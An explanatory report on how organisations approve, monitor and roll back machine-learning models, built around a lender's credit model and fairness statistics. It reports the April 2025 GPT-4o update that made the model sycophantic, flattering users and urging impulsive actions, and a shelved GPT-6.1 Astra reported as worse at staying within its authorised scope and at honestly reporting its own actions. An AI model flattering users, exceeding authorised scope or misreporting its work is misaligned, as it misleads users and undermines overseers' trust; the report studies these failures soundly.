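# Who decides on releasing and rolling back machine-learning models

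## What a release decision and a rollback are

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Lenders use models to score loan applicants, hospitals to mark suspicious regions on scans, and online shops to choose what each visitor sees. An organisation that relies on a model has to decide when it may start handling real cases and later, sometimes in a hurry, whether to withdraw it.

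A release puts a new model version, or a change to a live model, into use on real cases. Even a small change, such as an extra input, counts. A rollback replaces the live model with a fallback, which is most often an earlier version of the same model but can also be a few simple rules, human decisions, or nothing at all. The reasons for a rollback range from a drop in accuracy to the discovery that the model treats one group of people worse than another.

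### From training to live use

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its developers collect records of old loans, including what the lender knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. An algorithm adjusts a function until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible, and the developers test the result on loans they held back from training. The trained model is a file. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call the next step deployment, in which engineers build the model into a running system that users can reach. For the lender, that means connecting it to the application form, a feed of credit records, and a cut-off score above which the lender approves the loan. A fault in any of those connections can spoil the decisions even if the file is unchanged since testing.

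Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who look after live models, in fields from chatbots to finance. The engineers repeat a cycle of preparing data, experimenting with changes, evaluating and deploying the promising ones, and monitoring the result. They retrained their models at intervals from an hour to several months. None reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". Much of the retraining ran automatically, but engineers checked the test results themselves and approved each stage as a new version went out to a larger share of users.

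Each retrained version of a model needs its own release decision, so a lender that retrains monthly makes twelve a year for each model. Old versions accumulate, and some remain useful. *Guideline E-23* sets out what Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will expect of banks and insurers from May 2027. It covers a model's life from design through review, deployment and monitoring to decommissioning, after which OSFI will expect the institution to keep the model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback.

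### Why a sound model gets worse

A lender's model uses what the lender knows about an applicant, X, to predict whether the applicant will repay, Y. Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of applicants. For example, when the lender starts advertising to students, it gets a larger share of applicants with short credit histories than the training data contained. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of repayment given the same facts. After interest rates jump, for instance, applicants with the same income and debt as before may be less likely to repay. The usual remedy for both is to retrain the model on recent cases.

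Corrupted data can look just like drift but calls for different treatment. Suppose the supplier of credit records starts sending monthly income instead of yearly income. The model makes more mistakes, as it would under drift, but the true relation between income and repayment has not changed, and retraining on the faulty records teaches the model a false one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) that most methods for handling drift consider only retraining. They add two responses that engineers already use: alerting a person while the current model keeps running, and rolling back to the previous version when a retrained one turns out worse.

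These problems may not show up on the screens that engineers watch. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists a type of failure in which a system's speed, error rate and throughput stay within limits while the quality of its decisions falls. The error rate counts requests that the system failed to answer, so an inaccurate credit score delivered on time does not raise it. An engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed said that programming mistakes in machine learning "just silently cause errors" and leave the service running.

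The true outcome would expose the problem, but it comes late. Another of those engineers waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes never got any. A lender may wait a year for a borrower to default, and it cannot learn directly which of its refusals were mistakes, because the applicants it turned away never get the chance to repay. In the meantime, engineers watch the inputs and scores as a stand-in for accuracy, but only a rough one, because some changes in the data damage a model and others do no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that telling harmful changes from harmless ones without outcomes is still an open problem; their own method looks for disagreement between predictive models. False alarms are common, and one engineer in the interviews estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

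Replacing a model can also create problems for the people who work with it, which Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine in *Update Opacity*. A loan application that was refused in March may be approved in April with every entry on the form the same, and a loan officer who had learned when to trust the old scores may be unable to explain the difference. A model that is never updated becomes less accurate as the world changes, so Ferrario and Hatherley do not conclude that organisations should stop updating. Whoever decides on a release has to weigh that loss of accuracy against the loss of users' understanding.

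### Two kinds of "human in the loop"

Discussions of human control over AI often focus on the "human in the loop", which Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define in *Humans in the Loop* as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They chose this definition because most regulators think that way, but they call it problematic because people affect these systems in many other ways. The definition covers a loan officer who reads each score before signing, but not a person who decides whether the model should score anyone at all, even though that decision affects every applicant.

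The loan officer cannot do the other person's job by being more careful, because unequal treatment of a group shows up across hundreds of decisions taken together, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a person can have in a process, based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is a gate if the process produces no output without them, and a switch if it runs by default but they can stop or alter it. The same person can be a gate in one process and a switch in another. When the distinction is applied to whole models, the person who decides on release is normally a gate, because a candidate model stays out of use until someone signs. The person who decides on rollback is a switch, because the live model goes on scoring applicants unless someone intervenes. Neglecting the release decision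 may therefore keep a good model out of use, while neglecting the rollback decision may leave a bad one running. A firm that lets each night's retrained model go live automatically has no release gate and can only roll a model back once it is in use.

Baum and Laux also distinguish interventions by when they happen. Someone who can act before an output takes effect can change that output, while someone who reviews the logs weekly can change only the model's future behaviour. A rollback on Friday therefore does not help applicants the lender wrongly refused on Monday, who need a separate remedy. People can also set limits in advance, for instance by deciding before release what conditions would require withdrawing the model.

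For the organisational side, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with behaviour across many cases, and leads to recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system. A designer watches for drift and eventually retrains the model.
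- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

Release and rollback belong to the systemic and compliance layers, which are the subject here. The real-time layer is relevant mainly as a source of warnings. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example of a tool that detects bleeding on head scans, the radiologist overrides individual outputs, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues also assign monitoring fairness between groups to longer-term oversight, because it needs data from many decisions.

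### Who takes part

Organisations use different titles for the people around a model, but the work divides roughly as follows.

| Role | Work on the model | At a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains and documents it | Data scientist |
| Validator | Tests it independently of the team that built it | Model-risk specialist |
| Domain expert | Judges whether its outputs make sense in the field | Experienced underwriter |
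| Business manager | Runs the activity that depends on it | Head of consumer lending |
| Compliance officer | Checks its use against the law | Fair-lending specialist |
| Accountable owner | Answers by name for its release and continued use | Any of the above, or someone senior to them |

Validators exist because developers have a stake in seeing their models released. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, generally before the model is first used. Under the guidance, banks should define roles clearly, taking into account the misaligned incentives that can arise between model developers and testers.

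Separating the people who build a model from those who test it can keep the people best able to repair it from seeing what is wrong. This is easiest to see in American lending. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Many said that only the staff who test for discrimination may see data on race, for fear that modellers would build it into the model. At some firms the modellers may not see the test results either. One engineer described modellers who were told only that they had to change the model and had no way of knowing how. The business, rather than the modellers or the testers, decided whether to use a model despite a disparity.

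The accountable owner is the hardest role to find on an organisation chart. OSFI's "model owner" coordinates development, deployment and monitoring, but may be a whole unit and may also be the developer. Its "model approver", who has the authority to approve a model's use, may be a committee. A bank could fill both positions without any one person having to answer for the model. Formal titles may also matter less than they seem to. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) found that people negotiated who decided, according to expertise and confidence in the system's outputs, and often went beyond their formal roles. The study was small, based on diaries from one chatbot project and eight interviews, and a bank under regular inspection may well be stricter. But ownership can be unclear even in a careful design.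 When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the duties in a hiring system, they noticed a risk that responsibility would blur between its two designated overseers.

### A lender's credit model

This report's running example is a lender that has released a new credit model. The model scores 2,200 applicants a week, 2,000 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. The groups might differ by race, sex or age. Based on the scores, the lender approves 1,000 people (50%) in the larger group and 84 (42%) in the smaller one.

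The disparity ratio divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of the comparison group:

(84 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 2,000) = 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84

A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. At 0.84, the lender approves members of the smaller group 84% as often as members of the larger group. At equal rates it would approve 100 of the 200, so the gap is 16 people a week.

Lenders call this figure the adverse impact ratio. The people Black and colleagues interviewed named it as one of several tests in use, and firms differed over how large a disparity had to be before it prompted further analysis. The ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the gap. Approval rates of 5% and 4.2% would also give 0.84, though they differ by less than one percentage point. It also doesn't show the cause, which could be a faulty input, an input that acts as a proxy for race, or a real difference in how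 likely the applicants are to repay. The example assumes that the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to, but lenders often lack records of applicants' race and have to estimate it from surnames and places of residence.

Even so, the lender could easily miss the gap. It approves 1,084 of 2,200 applicants overall, or 49.3%. If it approved the smaller group at the same rate as the larger, it would approve 50% overall. Anyone who watched only total approvals would take that difference of 0.7 percentage points for normal weekly variation.

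Someone who computes the ratio then has to decide whether the model scores the next 2,200 people. A program could compute the ratio every night and restore the old model whenever the ratio fell below a set value, so why should a person make the final decision? If a person should, the lender has to choose between the developer, who can find out whether a faulty input caused the gap; the head of lending, who has the authority to halt the business that depends on the model; and someone who can do both.

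## How a model is approved for release

A release gate is the point at which someone approves a candidate model, rejects it or sends it back for more work. The lender's new credit model should have passed one before it scored its first applicant. Gates vary between organisations. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed usually described one to four stages of deployment, with names such as test, canary, shadow and staging. A thorough gate starts with tests on past cases, moves to a limited trial on live ones, and ends with a recorded approval.

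### Tests on past cases

The developers first freeze a candidate model and give it a version number. The version has to cover everything that affects a decision: the trained model file, the data and code that produced it, the list of inputs, and the cut-off score. If the lender tests the model with one cut-off and releases it with another, the test results don't describe the model in use.

An offline test runs the candidate on past cases whose outcomes the lender already knows. It shows the decision-maker how often the candidate would have been wrong and whether it beats the live model on the same cases. A model can do well on average but badly for one group, so one engineer in the interviews sorted the errors into categories and built a separate test set for each category where the model did poorly. Many teams also add failures from live use to their test sets so that they notice if a later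 version repeats them.

Offline tests can still be misleading. Several of the engineers had run into data leakage, in which the training data include information that won't be available when the live system makes a decision. For example, a lender's old files might record calls from the debt-collection department, which happen only after a borrower falls behind. A model that relies on those calls would do very well in offline tests but fail on new applicants.

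A fairness test repeats the measurement for each group. Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications*, worked through an example at AT&T's research laboratory, using partly simulated data. A company wants to offer discounts to customers who are likely to adopt a new service early. The first team stops before training a model because non-white customers make up only 5% of its sample, and the company requires at least 10% for every group. Six months later, a second team has better data and trains a model that is right 77.6% of the time, but its disparity ratio between the sexes is 0.79, below the company's permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2. The team retrains the model alongside a second one that predicts each customer's sex from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. The ratio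 rises to 0.88 and accuracy falls to 76.2%.

Next, a validator examines the work behind these numbers, even if the scores are good. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a change to a training program in which someone had swapped two variables. Accuracy stayed high, and the mistake was discovered only because a reviewer read the code. The validator can also tell the decision-maker which failures the tests would have missed. In riskier fields such as self-driving cars, some companies give all evaluation to a separate team.

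### Trials on real cases

In a shadow run, the candidate model scores real applicants alongside the live model, but the lender acts only on the live model's scores. Engineers learn whether the data feeds work and how many decisions would change, at no risk to applicants. The run can't show how people would have reacted to the new decisions, or whether applicants approved only by the candidate model would have repaid.

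A canary release uses the candidate model's decisions for only a small share of cases, mainly to limit the damage from unforeseen faults. If the lender uses the candidate for 5% of applicants, about 110 a week, a fault affects a twentieth as many people as it would after a full release.

A canary is also too small to be a good test of fairness. Only about 10 of the 110 applicants come from the smaller group. If their true approval rate is 42%, the lender will approve about four of them in a typical week, but two or six would not be unusual. The gap between the groups would take about 17 weeks to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), which is a common minimum for calling a difference real. A shadow run would reach that threshold in one week, because it covers all 2,200 applicants and the lender can count the approvals that the candidate model would have made.

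OpenAI had a different aim when it staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, a language model with strong hacking abilities. It initially limited access to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

An A/B test assigns cases at random to the live model (A) and the candidate (B) and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance must come from the models. The test compares only the results the organisation chose to measure. The more mature teams in Shankar and colleagues' interviews agreed with managers or customers on a product metric, such as the share of users who click on a result, before the first deployment. They promoted only changes that improved it. One engineer's team fully deployed a candidate when it led a significantly larger percentage of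 people to subscribe. A lender running a test for a few weeks can't wait for repayments, so it can compare only quick results, such as how many applicants accept the loan they are offered.

### Recording the approval

If all this goes well, someone approves the candidate. The approval should apply to one exact version and list its cut-off, test results, known weaknesses and fallback, along with the approver's name and any conditions. A program can then check for a matching approval before it loads a version into the live system.

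Dodwell and colleagues propose keeping a "bias history" for each project. Every step adds an entry on the groups the team checked, the test it used, any correction and whether the correction worked. People also record the reasons for their decisions, such as keeping an input that might be a proxy for race. If someone later complains about the model, the company can quickly find out who decided to use it, and then justify or correct the decision. Under this design, whoever moves a project to the next stage has accepted the risks of doing so.

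### What an automatic rule can settle

Many of these checks can run automatically. A blocking rule needs a measurement, a limit, and an instruction to stop the release if the candidate model falls outside the limit. A program applies the rule the same way to every version, even when the project is late.

| Check | A rule that blocks release | What a person still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A field is missing or outside its permitted range | Which values are plausible |
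| Accuracy | The candidate makes more errors than the live model | How much accuracy to give up for fairness |
| Fairness | The disparity ratio is below 0.8 | Which measure, which groups and which limit |
| A/B test | The agreed metric fails to improve | Which metric, and what to do if other evidence conflicts |
| Approval | No signed record matches the version | Whether to sign |

Choosing the limits is hard. An engineer who worked on alerts for live models told Shankar and colleagues that the software was the easy part and that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the levels that should trigger an alert. The lender's model, with its ratio of 0.84, would pass the rule in the AT&T example, but passing does not settle whether the lender should accept 16 fewer approvals a week in the smaller group.

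The choice of measure can matter even more. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants in the larger group would repay a loan, and 80 of the 200 in the smaller group. Suppose also that the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, in both groups alike. It then approves 900 + 100 = 1,000 people in the larger group and 72 + 12 = 84 in the smaller, which are the figures in the running example. Three reasonable measures now give three different answers:

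- Approval rates put the smaller group at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.84.
- Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, 90%.
- Among approved applicants, 86% of the smaller group would repay (72 of 84) against 90% of the larger, so the lender is slightly more lenient towards the smaller group.

To equalise the rates, the lender would have to approve 16 more people. At most eight of them would repay, because the model has already approved 72 of the 80 people who would. A program can enforce any of these measures, but someone must first decide which inequality matters, and that depends partly on why repayment differs between the groups.

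Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. In the AT&T example, the retrained model made 14 more errors per 1,000 customers. A person judged the loss minimal, and the legal and compliance staff confirmed that the team had dealt with the bias. That loss is easy to accept for a marketing discount, but a hospital might refuse 14 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients for the same gain in fairness. Lenders have to weigh accuracy against fairness under legal and commercial pressure.

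Dodwell and colleagues consider several steps impossible to automate by design, including deciding whether to drop a proxy, collect more data or retrain, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They suggest that experts in law or personnel, who can't attend every project, each write a guide of questions and answers for project teams. Teams then consult the expert only on questions the guide doesn't answer.

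### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deciding whether to approve a model is hardest when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI faced this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

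OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

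The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review:

- Offline evaluations covered skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress.
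- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

No test in the review measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update on the testers' unease alone. It launched the update because users had reacted positively, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got it back first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model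 update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives 29 April as the planned date for paying users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. The winning candidate, known internally as HH, did well in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. In that case, the company had a more specific warning than the review recorded.

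Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that GG had brought in March.

Much of the problem lay in the evidence used to judge the update. User approval had helped to train the update and then helped to evaluate it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in the A/B test too. The test therefore gave little independent evidence that the training had improved the model. The results also included no measure of sycophancy, so even a more cautious person would have had none to consult. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

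But the people deciding also made a mistake when they overrode the hands-on testing without finding out what was wrong. That testing existed to catch what the other checks missed. Waiting would have left users with the version they already had. A critical commentary, *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, argues that a team has to work out why its testers are uneasy before deciding to launch anyway.

The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to OpenAI. It argues that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check, that models often feel odd during development, and that relying on a qualitative judgement "feels risky". Whether testers' unease should block a release depends largely on how often they feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine, which OpenAI has not published. If that happens with most updates, blocking on unease alone would stop many good releases.

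In this case, someone who knew how the training worked could have seen that the A/B test had the same bias, but stopping a launch that users seemed to like would also have required authority over the product. OpenAI writes only that "we decided", so it's unclear whether anyone involved had both the knowledge and the authority.

### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The critical commentary found no specific commitment to avoid repeating the April decision. The promise to block a launch on qualitative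 evidence comes close to one, but OpenAI did not say who could invoke it or how strong the concerns would have to be.

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce small updates. Its *Model Release Notes* include, for example, a March 2026 entry on an update that reduced teaser-style phrases in answers. Five entries between January and May 2026 describe changes to the style or quality of its "Instant" models, but none lists known limitations.

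OpenAI has also broadened its testing. In 2025 it said its research on emotional reliance, in which users come to depend on the chatbot, was not yet part of the deployment process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for emotional reliance among users under 18. It also describes new alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. These evaluations can block a model even from internal use, and a period of restricted use follows before more staff get access. OpenAI links these safeguards to Astra's hacking ability and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the GPT-4o case may have had little to do with them.

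In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned release over a model's behaviour. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), but it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, identifies these as keeping to the scope it was authorised to work in and reporting its own actions. Because OpenAI had test scores to support its decision, the case doesn't show whether the company would now stop a launch on its testers' unease alone.

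### Changes that escape the gate

An approval process can stop only the changes that people submit to it, and many changes don't look like a new model. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that no launch is "small".

Engineers at large companies told Shankar and colleagues that they mostly changed configuration files rather than the main program, which kept each change easy to review. But even a small edit can drastically change how a whole system behaves, which researchers at Google call the "changing anything changes everything" principle. One example is changing the default value of a single input from 0 to −1.

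Raising a cut-off score can lower the disparity ratio without any change to the trained file. Suppose the lender becomes worried about losses and raises the cut-off until it approves 30% of the larger group instead of 50%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, approvals in the smaller group fall from 42% to about 23%, and the ratio drops from 0.84 to 0.78. A lender that tests only new files would not notice.

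A new prompt can affect all of a language model's answers in the same way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the April update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's first fix was another prompt change, which reached users within hours.

Even a change to a simple setting can go wrong. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions at two settings. By mistake, the change also shortened it at the Extended setting, which is meant for longer reasoning. OpenAI restored the old level on 4 February.

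Scheduled retraining can produce new versions too often for a person to study each one. A lender that retrains nightly can instead approve the retraining procedure once, let automatic rules check each version, and call in a person when a version breaks a limit.

A badly chosen limit can still let a model get worse gradually. Suppose the lender retrains monthly and blocks any version whose disparity ratio is more than 0.01 below the previous version's. If the ratio drops by 0.005 a month, every version passes, and the ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.78 in a year. If the lender also compared each candidate with the last version that a person approved, using the same limit, it would block the third month's version.

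## How unfairness is found after release

The lender approves 50% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, but this gap barely shows in its overall approval rate. To notice it, someone has to keep computing results for each group separately for as long as the model is in use.

### What to measure

Three kinds of measure are common, and they become available at very different times.

| Measure | What the lender compares between groups | When it can do so |
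|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of applicants approved | The same week |
| Error rates | Share of good borrowers refused, and of bad borrowers approved | After the loans run their course, and only in part |
| Calibration | Whether predicted chances of repayment match actual repayment | After the loans run their course, for approved applicants only |

Calibration is the least familiar of the three. In the running example, 90% of approved applicants in the larger group and 86% in the smaller group would repay. If the model had predicted 90% for both, it would be well calibrated for the larger group but would overestimate repayment in the smaller one.

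### How a model that passed its tests becomes unfair

The simplest cause of a gap in approval rates after release is a change in who applies. Suppose a model approves 55% of applicants with long credit histories and 25% of those with short ones, whichever group they belong to. If one applicant in six in each group has a short history, the model approves 50% of each group. Then an advertising campaign brings in many young people from the smaller group, and the share of its applicants with short histories rises to 43%. The group's approval rate falls to 42%, although the model still treats identical records the same way.

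A change in the data or the economy can do the same. If a credit bureau stops reporting rent payments, this most hurts the scores of renters who have never had a loan, and one group may contain more of them. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) describes tests of credit scoring over several years, including a simulated recession. Although the model's architecture stayed the same, the gap between racial groups varied from about 1 to 3 percentage points in selection rates and from 1 to 8 in one error rate. The swings were largest in the recession, when inputs about employment gained influence.

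A model's decisions can also affect the data used to retrain it. The lender retrains on loans it has made, so if the old model always refused a certain kind of applicant, the new one gets no evidence that the refusals were wrong. A refused applicant may also borrow from a more expensive lender, fall behind on payments and apply again with a worse record. Such cycles can perpetuate unfairness even if the developers built the model to be fair, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

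The longest record of these changes comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues, in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), used 1.7 million operations on US veterans to study models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, so the gap widened. The same model's accuracy gap between men and women also widened. Its calibration gap between men and women narrowed, but only because calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women.

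Updating the models did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Davis and colleagues also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever calibration worsened across the whole patient population. Recalibration made the pneumonia model more accurate for both races but left the gap between them. In the surgical model, it improved calibration more for men, who had over 90% of the operations, and in later years the calibration gap between the sexes was larger than in the model that was never updated. The study is exploratory, but it gives a good reason to measure each group again after every update.

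Once the lender knows the outcomes, it can measure an update's effect by running the old and new versions on the same cases. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines how reliable such paired comparisons are. It concludes that anyone who claims an update reduced a disparity needs an explicit margin for what counts as a reduction, and should report each group's results separately. Otherwise, a gap that shrank because results got worse for the better-treated group would be counted as an improvement.

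### Testing the lender's gap

Approval rates vary from week to week by chance, so the lender first has to ask whether a gap of 8 percentage points could be luck. A two-proportion test divides the gap by its standard error, calculated as if both groups had the same approval rate of 49.3%. For one week:

z = (0.50 − 0.42) ÷ √(0.493 × 0.507 × (1/2,000 + 1/200)) = 0.08 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 2.2

By chance alone, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of weeks, so the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual level. If the rates stay the same for four weeks, the lender has four times as many applicants, the standard error halves, and z rises to 4.3. A fair model would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 50,000 four-week periods.

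The same gap passes the best-known rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. US agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the lender's ratio is 84%. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which concern hiring. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

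The rule's official standing is now in doubt because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, but the commission had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. The law firm DLA Piper's *US federal* updates still advise employers to monitor for adverse impact.

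The test and the rule give different results because the test checks for any gap, while the four-fifths rule checks whether the gap is large. With enough data, the test will detect even a trivial gap. With half a million applicants in the same proportions, approval rates of 50% and 49.5% would give a z of 2.0, though the ratio would be 0.99. The four-fifths rule doesn't account for chance. If the lender's true ratio is 0.84, the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 in about three weeks out of ten.

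More data would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. After four weeks, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 0.77 to 0.91. By then the lender can be confident that the model approves the smaller group less often, but it would take about twelve weeks to tell whether the model breaks the four-fifths rule.

Even if the lender were certain that the gap was real, it might still not know the cause. It can repair a broken data feed, but if the gap comes from an advertising campaign that attracted people with short credit histories, someone has to judge whether a short history is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Acting on an alert also has drawbacks. The question of when to act is unsettled in medicine too. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists whether and when a change in fairness warrants pausing a tool among the matters for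 researchers and policymakers to address.

### False alarms and sequential tests

A lender that monitors its model will run the test many times. Suppose the model is fair and the lender tests each week's applicants separately at the 5% level. The chance of no alarm in twelve weeks is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. If the lender instead pooled all the data since release at each check, that chance would be about one in five, but it would keep rising as the checks continued. Testing several groups and measures adds further chances of a false alarm.

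One remedy is to make each check stricter, for example by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and so on. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5%, but later checks become so strict that they can miss real problems for a long time.

Sequential tests allow continual checking without this penalty. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains one as a betting game. An imaginary gambler who suspects the model of favoring the larger group starts with $1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. If she stakes 16% of her money each time, she wins that amount when the model approves only the applicant from the larger group, loses it when the model approves only the one from the smaller group, and otherwise keeps what she has. If the model approves both groups at the same rate, wins and losses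 are equally likely, so on average her money doesn't grow. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The lender can therefore check her total every day and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

At the lender's approval rates, the gambler wins on 29% of pairs and loses on 21%. With 200 pairs a week, she reaches $20 in a little over two weeks on average if she knows the best stake for this gap in advance. In Chugg and colleagues' method, she starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as results come in, which takes longer. In their experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the method almost always detected an unfair model sooner than conventional tests with the same rate of false alarms.

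The lender can also set a limit on the gap it tolerates, so that the gambler profits only if the actual gap is larger. If the limit is 5 percentage points, the lender's gap of 8 exceeds it by only 3, and detection takes about seven times as long as it would with no tolerated gap. A person still has to choose the limit.

A monitor can also separate kinds of change that need different responses. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does this for models that predict which homeowners will repay a mortgage early, though it tests accuracy, not fairness between groups. When interest rates fall, many more people repay early, and the team only has to adjust the predicted level of repayment. If the scores no longer distinguish between borrowers, the model itself needs review. On US mortgages from 2016 onwards, the alarm for the level went off in January 2018, but the main test for the second problem,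 which had a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms, raised no alarm.

A monitor designed to avoid false alarms can miss real changes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a simulation with 21 models and a monitor that adds up how far the gap between groups exceeds a limit of 0.1. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately because they had never met the limit, and five more about seven or eight steps after conditions began to change. It never flagged the other seven. In one of those, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, which was above the limit, but not far enough or long enough to trigger the alarm.

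### What the lender cannot see

These calculations assume that the lender knows each applicant's group, but estimates based on surnames and addresses contain mistakes. Suppose the lender labels 200 applicants a week as members of the smaller group, but only 150 of them are, and it places 50 actual members in the larger group. If these mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the measured approval rates are 44% and 49.8%. The ratio rises to 0.88 and z for one week falls to 1.6, so the test raises no alarm.

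The error can also make the model look less fair than it is. The members the lender misses may live in richer, more mixed neighbourhoods and be approved more often. If the model approves 60% of them, the measured ratio drops to 0.79, and the lender appears to break the four-fifths rule when it doesn't.

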